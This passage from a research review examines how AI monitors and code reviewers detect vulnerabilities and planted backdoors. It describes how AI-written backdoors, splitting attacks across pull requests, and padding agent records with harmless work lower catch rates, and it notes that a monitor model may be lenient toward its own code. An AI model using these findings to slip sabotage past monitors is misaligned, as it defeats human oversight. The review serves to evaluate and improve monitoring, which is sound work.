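The probe's drop to 55% on the 125 pairs whose fix removed code probably comes from its training data, where most fixes added code. Many fixes add a check, such as a line that returns an error if a length exceeds the buffer size, so a probe can learn that the version with more checks is safe. That rule doesn't help when the fix deletes an unsafe call, and it gives the wrong answer when the fix replaces several faulty checks with one correct one.

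Alternatively, removals may have their own recognizable pattern that the probe didn't learn because it was trained on too few of them. Training a probe on a large collection of fixes that remove code would distinguish between the two explanations.

Matching the pairs by length doesn't solve this problem. Even if all 125 pairs with a longer vulnerable function were among the 564 of similar length, the patched function would still be longer in the other 439, or 78%. Length differences under 5% are probably too small for a probe to measure from averaged activations, so length itself is an unlikely explanation. But in a function of 200 lines, 5% is ten lines, which is more than enough for an added check.

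### The objection that the function is not enough

The models in these tests read each function without the rest of the program. Risse and colleagues argue that more than 90% of functions in the most widely used datasets can't be judged that way. If a model can't tell from the function alone whether it is dangerous, giving both versions the same verdict is reasonable. Risse and colleagues also surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability detection with machine learning, published in leading journals and conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% defined the task as judging a single function.

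But missing context does less to explain why a model would rank the two versions wrongly. For example, adding a check for zero to the function that divides by `num_splits` makes it safer whatever its callers do, so a model that rated the versions by risk should score the one without the check higher. The "yes" probabilities did not show this ranking.

Li and colleagues tested the objection by supplying context. For each pair they collected the definitions that both versions rely on, including the functions they call, the functions those call in turn, and the relevant data types. The context averaged about 13,200 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for the function-level code. They ran 13 models on 400 of their 2,000 pairs.

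When models saw only the function and scoring was ordinary, most had an accuracy between 50% and 55%. With context and scoring based on the models' reasons, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs. It flagged both versions in about 10% of pairs. These rounded figures imply that it cleared both in about half of the pairs and reversed the verdicts in about 3%. Missing the flaw had therefore replaced flagging both versions as the most common failure.

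Li and colleagues argue that the remaining false alarms rarely come from overlooking the fix. They read the explanations for patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and the older DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. V3 was wrong on 16 of these, and six of its explanations ignored the fix. According to one, the code never checked whether a number of packets was zero, although the fix had added that check. R1 was wrong on 21, and only two of its explanations ignored the fix. The other 19 mentioned the fix but wrongly called it inadequate. The sample excludes functions that both models got wrong, where ignoring the fix may be more common.

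The improvement can't be attributed to context alone, because Li and colleagues also gave the models other help. They named the vulnerable version's actual type of weakness in the prompt, used comments to mark the lines that could be involved, and instructed the model to concentrate on those lines. Someone reviewing unknown code has neither the weakness type nor the marked lines. Li and colleagues also didn't penalize some false alarms on patched functions. GPT-4o graded the models' reasons, and a manual check found that it was right in 91 of 99 cases.

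Directing the model to the right lines may account for much of the gain. A vulnerability usually occupies a few lines of a long function, and *Learning to Focus* reports that models detected more vulnerabilities after training on extracts around the lines most likely to matter. To isolate the effect of context, an evaluator would add or remove the surrounding code while keeping the prompt and scoring fixed.

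In the tests by Li and colleagues, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, except when the models saw only the function. This supports the objection, because a test that few readers could pass can't distinguish a good model from a poor one. But the scoring could also be the cause. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that studies that judge the explanation find gaps of 10 to 15 percentage points between small and leading models, while studies that judge only the verdict find much smaller gaps.

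Wrong labels don't fully explain the poor results either. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on generated C programs, whose labels are correct by construction. They changed the programs' structure and behavior to see whether the models' answers changed accordingly, and concluded that the models relied more on familiar patterns than on reasoning. Generated programs are simpler than real ones, so the result may not carry over exactly to real code.

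### A 64% result that depends on the answer

Wang and Huang report that their system, Phoenix, reached a pair-correct rate of 64.4% on all 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set. Phoenix uses open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier system in which several GPT-4o agents debated each function reached 18.6%, and another in which a model looked up similar vulnerabilities reached 21.4%.

Phoenix uses three agents in sequence. The first receives both versions of the function, the public description of the vulnerability and the programmer's note on the fix. It removes unrelated code, which shortens the average function from 5,298 characters to 911. The second compares the shortened versions and writes a rule that the patched one satisfies and the vulnerable one breaks. For the function that divides by `num_splits`, the rule might be that it must return an error before dividing if `num_splits`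 is zero. The third checks each version against the rule.

The rule comes from comparing the code with its fix, so the last agent is told what distinguishes the two versions. The 64.4% is therefore not comparable with results from a model that sees only one function, and Phoenix could not check new code that has no fix yet. The experiment does show that a fairly small model can often tell the versions apart once it has a precise rule to check. Adding the rule raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.35, depending on the model and setup. But Phoenix still failed on more than a third of the pairs, so the lack of a rule is not the only difficulty.

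A rule is legitimate help if it exists before anyone reviews the code, as the problem statement does in a programming competition.

### Changing the author and changing the backdoor

Debsarkar and Nahata tested their Sonnet 5 monitor with the same author swap they had used on the bag-of-words classifier. For each program, the monitor wrote up to three sentences describing the most suspicious thing it found, then gave a score. The table covers the problems on which Sonnet 5 had produced a working backdoor under the dataset's looser definition, 99 for the classifier and 98 for the monitor.

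| Honest programs by | Backdoored programs by | Monitor's AUROC | Bag-of-words AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.944 | 0.789 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.966 | 0.905 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.755 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.819 | 0.749 |

Replacing people's honest programs with Sonnet 5's raised the monitor's result only from 0.944 to 0.966, a difference within the noise of repeated scoring. When the monitor scored the same programs again about six hours later, it gave between 41% and 72% of them exactly the same score, depending on who wrote them and whether they were backdoored.

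Replacing the older models' backdoors with Sonnet 5's lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.944 to 0.755 but raised the classifier's from 0.789 to 0.953. These opposite changes are strong evidence that the monitor was not relying on the cues that the classifier used.

Much of the monitor's decline came from the 40 Sonnet 5 backdoors that failed the validity checks. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were real, the AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.904. The smaller set of problems may also have contributed to the difference.

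### When the sabotage fails

Debsarkar and Nahata also ran the monitor on the 623 problems for which they had taken one attempted backdoor each. Only 14 of these attempts worked. When Sonnet 5 wrote both programs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.566 and the classifier's was 0.750.

A lower AUROC is better here, because a perfect detector that recognized the 14 working backdoors and treated all the other programs alike would score about 0.51. The classifier's 0.750 must come almost entirely from differences unrelated to harm.

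The contrast was even greater when people wrote the honest programs. The classifier's AUROC was 0.981, while the monitor's was 0.446, slightly worse than chance. On average, the monitor gave suspicion scores of 6.9 to the human-written honest programs, 6.6 to the mostly failed backdoors, and 78.8 to the older models' backdoors.

These results show that the monitor responds to something in the backdoored programs other than their author's style. We can't tell whether it responds to the harm or only to the strangeness of the edit, because no program contains an equally strange but harmless edit. If a failed attempt contains no special case, a monitor that looks for odd conditions would also give it a low score. The backdoors with illegal triggers come closest to a control, but the monitor scored some of them high and others low.

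### Self-preference and the number of monitors

Sonnet 5 may judge its own code more leniently. On average, it scored its own honest programs 3.4 and people's honest programs 6.9. It scored its own backdoors 37.6 and the older models' backdoors 73.8. Such leniency would raise the AUROC when applied to honest code and lower it when applied to backdoors.

A monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written none of these programs, also gave Sonnet 5's honest programs lower scores than those written by people, averaging 26.8 against 34.9. Sonnet 5's code may just look cleaner. But both models come from the same company, so they may prefer the same style.

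The swaps affected the Haiku monitor in much the same way. Replacing the honest programs raised its AUROC from 0.875 to 0.904, and replacing the backdoors lowered it to 0.729. On the problems where both backdoors were real, its AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.822 when Sonnet 5's backdoors replaced the older models'. This drop was smaller than the Sonnet monitor's, which is consistent with Sonnet 5 being somewhat lenient toward its own backdoors, but only 47 problems had usable Haiku scores.

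The Haiku results also depend on a repeated run. Debsarkar and Nahata first limited Haiku's answers to 512 tokens, and about half of the answers on the 623 problems with attempted backdoors were cut off before the score. Doubling the limit on the smaller set of working backdoors prevented nearly all of these cutoffs.

Two monitors from one company are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Nobody has tried an author swap on the 24 open models that Jha tested, and they might behave differently.

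### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Differences between the two sets of pairs probably explain part of the disagreement. The two versions of a PrimeVul function share most of their text, so a model that reacts mainly to a function's subject or style will judge both alike. The programs in each backdoor pair share much less text, so testing on them can't show whether a single edit would change a monitor's verdict.

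The monitor for backdoored programs also had more information, because it could compare a complete program with a statement of what the program should do. The function reviewers had to guess what callers might pass in. Backdoors also often add a strange condition that a reader can point to, while a vulnerability is often a missing check.

Differences between the models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The open model phi-4 was tested in both ways. On the C functions, its net score was 0.042, with an interval that only just excludes zero. On the standard backdoor test set, its AUROC was close enough to the classifier's 0.806 that Debsarkar and Nahata call the comparison borderline. But the difference in authors in that set may have raised phi-4's score.

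One experiment could separate these explanations. Debsarkar and Nahata have 427 pairs in which Sonnet 5 edited its own honest program, but they report monitor scores only for separately written programs. An evaluator could select the pairs whose backdoors work, make a third version of each honest program with a harmless edit of similar size, and run the monitor on all three versions with the problem statement. If the monitor gave the clean and backdoored versions the same verdict, the shared text would be the main obstacle. If it flagged only the backdoored version, the function reviewers' difficulty would more likely come from the missing context or the kind of flaw.

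## How the subtlety of the edit changes detection rates

Some harmful edits are harder to notice than others, which may be part of the reason why monitors did so much better on backdoors than on vulnerable functions. Researchers often call such edits subtle, but the word covers four different properties:

- **Size:** how many characters or lines the edit changes.
- **Rarity:** how seldom the harm acts, for example the share of permitted inputs that trigger it.
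- **Resemblance to a mistake:** how easily a reviewer could take the edit for an ordinary slip.
- **Surroundings:** how much harmless material the monitor reads along with the edit.

The 2003 kernel backdoor was subtle in all four ways. One character made it harmful, it acted only on an odd combination of options, it looked like a common typing error, and it was surrounded by the code of an entire kernel. Most edits are subtle in only some of these ways. The seven-line backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues planted was small and sat among hundreds or thousands of harmless functions, but nobody would write it by accident. Deleting a permission check also changes very little text, but it affects every request from someone without permission.

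The four properties may affect detection differently. Rarity makes a flaw much harder for ordinary tests to catch. A flaw that acts on 10% of inputs gets past 20 randomly chosen tests about 12% of the time, while one that acts on 1% gets past them 82% of the time. But the condition `if customer == 4417` appears in the code a monitor reads whether that customer receives one invoice a year or half of all invoices. A very narrow condition might even raise the suspicion score because it looks odd.

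### Why low detection can't define subtlety

If an evaluator labels an edit subtle because monitors missed it, then monitors catch subtle edits less often by definition. This would happen even with a monitor that flags half of all programs at random. The edits it missed would be labeled subtle, so its catch rate on them would be zero, but if it read the same programs again, it would catch about half of them.

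OpenAI's contractors were supposed to keep an inserted bug only if an AI reviewer missed it at least once. This made the test harder, but we can't tell from the rule what made those bugs hard to find.

An edit may also escape detection because it does no harm, as with most of the Sonnet 5 backdoors that failed the trigger checks. The Sonnet 5 monitor was mostly right to clear these broken backdoors, but they would count as the subtlest in the set if subtlety were defined by low scores.

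Evaluators can avoid the problem by measuring each property before they run the monitor. They can count the changed lines and the surrounding tokens, and estimate the share of permitted inputs that trigger the harm. They need human raters who haven't seen the monitor's scores to judge how much the edit resembles a mistake.

### Changing one property at a time

To measure how one property of an edit affects detection, it is better to make several planted versions of the same base program that differ only in that property, and to repeat this for many base programs. Comparing a small edit in one program with a large edit in another doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two differ in many other ways. To test the effect of file length, an evaluator could place the same planted function in files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Each file needs its own clean version and control edit,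 with the same surrounding material.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that tests of how agents cope with long inputs pair tasks across lengths, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of length, and repeat the runs at each length.

*WitnessGym* (2026) follows part of this design, although it tests agents on writing a test that exposes a bug rather than on monitoring code. It holds the type of bug fixed and divides 400 cases evenly among four lengths of execution context, the part of the program's run that an agent has to follow to reach the bug. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 36 percentage points lower on long contexts than on short ones. But the short and long groups contain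 different cases, so the long ones may also be harder in other ways. Using the same base programs at every length would avoid this problem and, as in other paired comparisons, narrow the margin of error.

The evaluator must also hold the false-positive rate fixed. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue for this because a monitor's operator can stop or review only a small share of harmless activity. They compare catch rates with the false-positive rate kept below 10%. Fixing the rate also matters in tests of subtlety because the property under test can change the scores of clean versions too. The table shows two invented monitors that read short and long files.

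| Monitor and file | Catch rate at a threshold of 50 | False-positive rate at a threshold of 50 | Catch rate at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, short | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| D, long | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| E, short | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| E, long | 55% | 0% | 80% |

On long files, monitor D loses much of its ability to detect the harm and flags many clean files too. Monitor E detects the harm as well as it does on short files but gives all long files lower scores, which a lower threshold would correct. With the threshold left at 50, however, D seems unaffected by length and E seems to get worse. Both columns of catch rates are useful, since someone who runs a monitor with one threshold for all files would get the 55%.

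### Backdoors by older models and by Sonnet 5

A newer model might write subtler backdoors. Debsarkar and Nahata compared how often their Sonnet 5 monitor caught backdoors written by older models and by Sonnet 5 for the same problems. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 2% of the honest human-written programs.

| Backdoors compared | Problems | Older models' caught | Sonnet 5's caught | Difference (95% interval) |
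|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the validity checks | 99 | 77% | 37% | 40 points (28 to 52) |
| Both backdoors passed the checks | 54 | 78% | 61% | 17 points (0.02 to 32) |

Before the checks, Sonnet 5's backdoors seemed far harder to catch. Most of that difference probably came from broken backdoors, since 59 of the 99 worked. If the monitor caught 61% of those 59, it caught 36 programs. That is 36% of the original 99, which accounts for nearly all of the original 37% detection rate. Dropping 45 problems may also have changed the result.

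The remaining 17-point difference is uncertain. Its interval barely excludes zero, and its size depends on the threshold. It is 19 points at a 1% false-positive rate and 8 points at 5%, where the interval includes zero. The difference also depends on how ties are handled, because the monitor gives whole-number scores and many honest programs share the score at the threshold. Debsarkar and Nahata flagged a random share of the tied programs to reach a false-positive rate of exactly 2%. If they had flagged only programs above the threshold, the catch rates would have been 74% and 54%.

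The choice of honest programs used to set the threshold has a larger effect. With Sonnet 5's honest programs instead of people's, the monitor caught 83% of the older models' backdoors and 74% of Sonnet 5's. A monitor deployed on Sonnet 5 would mostly read Sonnet 5's honest code, so its catch rate in use is probably closer to 74% than to 61%.

Even if the difference is real, it can't be traced to one of the four properties. Debsarkar and Nahata prompted Sonnet 5 for a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, but didn't measure whether its backdoors resembled mistakes more than the older ones did. The backdoors in the two groups may also differ in size and rarity. An evaluator could measure all three properties on the 54 pairs and check which predicts the monitor's score.

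Attacks that someone has refined against a monitor are harder to detect than those in a fixed test set, so catch rates like these may be too optimistic.

### Harmless activity around the harmful action

There is better evidence on how the material around the harmful part affects detection, because researchers have added harmless material to a record while keeping the harmful part unchanged. Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding agents' records often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used records longer than 100,000 tokens. The runs in MonitoringBenchHonest are even shorter, at about 30,000 characters.

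Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of records in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original records.

These multiples apply to misses, so a monitor with a smaller multiple can still catch fewer actions if it missed more at first. If a monitor missed 1% of actions in short records, 30 times as many misses would lower its catch rate from 99% to 70%. If it missed 20%, twice as many would lower its catch rate from 80% to 60%.

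In a second test, Martin and Roger inserted one plainly malicious command into a clean record. All three models detected it less often in long records than in short ones. An edit that is obvious in a short record can therefore be hard to find in a long one.

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean records. They asked for yes-or-no verdicts and did not measure the false-positive rate precisely, so the results for one model at different lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models. The results also don't show whether the models behaved like monitor D, which lost the ability to detect the harm, or like monitor E, which only became less likely to flag long records in general. Measuring the false-positive rate separately at each length would distinguish the two.

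Having the monitor reason more usually raised the catch rate. So did asking it for a verdict more often as the record grew, because it could then judge the harmful action soon after it happened, though more verdicts also mean more chances of a false alarm. Reminders to look for malicious actions, inserted after every tool call, helped with the obvious commands but not with the firewall records when these had 300,000 tokens of harmless work on both sides. Training GPT-4.1 on synthetic examples greatly improved its results on a very similar test but made no significant difference on the lengthened firewall records.

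### Scoring a ledger instead of the whole record

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also measured what happens to clean records. They used a SHADE-Arena task in which an agent reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They lengthened records of this task with harmless email and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted a violation such as a payment to the wrong person. Each record with a violation had a clean partner without it.

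A monitor scored each record from 1 to 5. The suspicion gap is the mean score of the planted records minus the mean score of the clean ones. For complete pairs, this equals the average difference within pairs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank to about zero in the longest records. Beyond 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could give clean records higher scores than planted ones.

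Long records led to false suspicion in this study and to missed harm in Martin and Roger's. These results are compatible because a monitor that can no longer distinguish planted from clean records will make both kinds of error, and its prompt and threshold determine which is more common.

As a remedy, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues propose splitting the work between two models. The first reads the whole record and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who was supposed to receive a payment and who received it. Its neutral prompt doesn't ask whether anything is wrong. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most of the four kinds of violation, even in records of more than 50,000 tokens.

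The improvement may not come from the ledger alone. The model that writes it gets a different prompt for each kind of violation, specifying which facts to collect, while the ordinary monitor is told only to look for suspicious behavior in general. Giving the ordinary monitor the same hint would show how much the ledger itself adds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the seven models tested, gained little on the harder kinds of violation.

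In one of the four kinds, added material makes up only about 6% of the longest records, compared with 53% to 58% in the others. Most of the length of the 6% kind must come from something else, so comparing its short and long records doesn't isolate the effect of added material.

A gap of 1.5 points also doesn't determine how many violations the monitor would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. If every score rose by one point, the gap would stay the same but false alarms would increase. The method looks promising but still needs testing on code, with newer models and a fixed false-positive rate.

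### One attack in four sets of pull requests

Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of changes that others review before it joins the project. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, planted 208 attacks in ten open-source projects and presented each one to AI reviewers in four ways, for a total of 832 versions:

- as a single pull request
- as several pull requests, each with one part of the attack
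- as the same series with 16 ordinary pull requests in between
- as a series in which each part shares a pull request with an ordinary change, under a description that covers both

The versions differ only in how they present the attack, and all of them leave the project with the same vulnerability. Wang and colleagues confirmed the vulnerability by running an exploit, which failed on the original project and succeeded once the whole attack was in place. The project's own tests still passed.

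The table gives the share of attacks detected. An attack counts as detected if at least one comment identifies the planted harm and links it to a contributing pull request. The last row is a simple average of the six systems.

| Model and reviewer | Single | Series | Series with ordinary pull requests | Shared with ordinary changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
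| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |
| Average | 62% | 64% | 56% | 51% |

Splitting an attack across several pull requests did not make it harder to detect overall, even though each edit was smaller, possibly because the reviewer had several chances to notice the harm. Combining the harmful edits with ordinary changes in the same pull requests lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with splitting alone. This version both added harmless code and changed the description, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

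Wang and colleagues also compared reviewing pull requests one at a time with reviewing them all together. The next table shows how detection changed when they added 24 ordinary pull requests. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout.

| Reviewer | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% to 50% | 56% to 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% to 60% | 67% to 22% |
| Copilot | 62% to 54% | 61% to 22% |

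The harmless material lowered detection much more when the reviewer had to judge it together with the attack than when it was only part of the project's history, where detection fell by 8 to 11 points. This suggests measuring an attack's surroundings by the amount of text under review, since the size of the whole project may matter much less. The history could also help the reviewer, since blocking access to it lowered detection by 4 to 11 points.

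The reviewers sometimes found the relevant code but still missed the attack. In one case, the reviewer correctly described both harmful changes but mistook them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience, an error that more searching would not have prevented.

In PRWeaver, each system reviewed each version once, so differences of a few points may be noise. Wang and colleagues also report no false-positive rate, so a system may score well partly because it comments on almost everything. They could estimate the rate from the ordinary pull requests that the reviewers also read.

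### Accidental bugs in larger changes

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that surroundings had a similar effect on the detection of accidental bugs. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private industry projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An AI reviewer succeeds if it identifies that bug in its five highest-ranked comments.

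They used logistic regression to relate the chance of success to properties of the pull request and the bug, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio below 1 means success becomes less likely as the property increases.

| Property | Odds ratio | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| More changed lines (one standard deviation on a log scale) | 0.591 | 70% becomes 58% |
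| One more kind of change, such as tests or configuration | 0.795 | 70% becomes 65% |
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.621 | 50% becomes 72% |
| Severe bug | 1.906 | 50% becomes 66% |

Project size had no significant effect once the model accounted for the size of the change. PRWeaver also found that material outside the text under review mattered less.

These are associations between different pull requests, so they can't prove that size itself lowers detection. Large changes may contain different kinds of bug, and the regression can adjust only for recorded properties. PRWeaver's matched versions are stronger evidence on this point, but CRBugBench covers far more projects and uses real mistakes.

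Here too, finding the right file was rarely the main difficulty. The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Reviewers may therefore give each part of a larger change less attention, even if they open every file.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs in the open-source projects, while Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. Results from early 2026 on how subtlety affects detection may therefore not apply to current models.

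### Obvious backdoors in large executables

The same caution applies to BinaryAudit, a test in which Grabowski and colleagues hid backdoors in executables. In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors they call "relatively obvious". They judged this from their knowledge of the planted code, independently of the models' results, so the label isn't circular. But the agents had to work from machine code, where an obvious line of source code may be hard to spot.

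Grabowski and colleagues report that the agents did better on small executables than on large ones. They did not place the same backdoor in programs of different sizes, though, so the 49% can't be attributed to the amount of surrounding code. They also did not include a set of subtler backdoors for comparison.

The ranking also depends on false alarms. On Quesma's results page, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors with a 17% false-positive rate, while a version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false alarms. The second result is arguably better, despite the lower detection rate. But there are only 33 tasks in three categories, so the false-positive rates come from a small number of clean executables. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use, and confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of clean programs.
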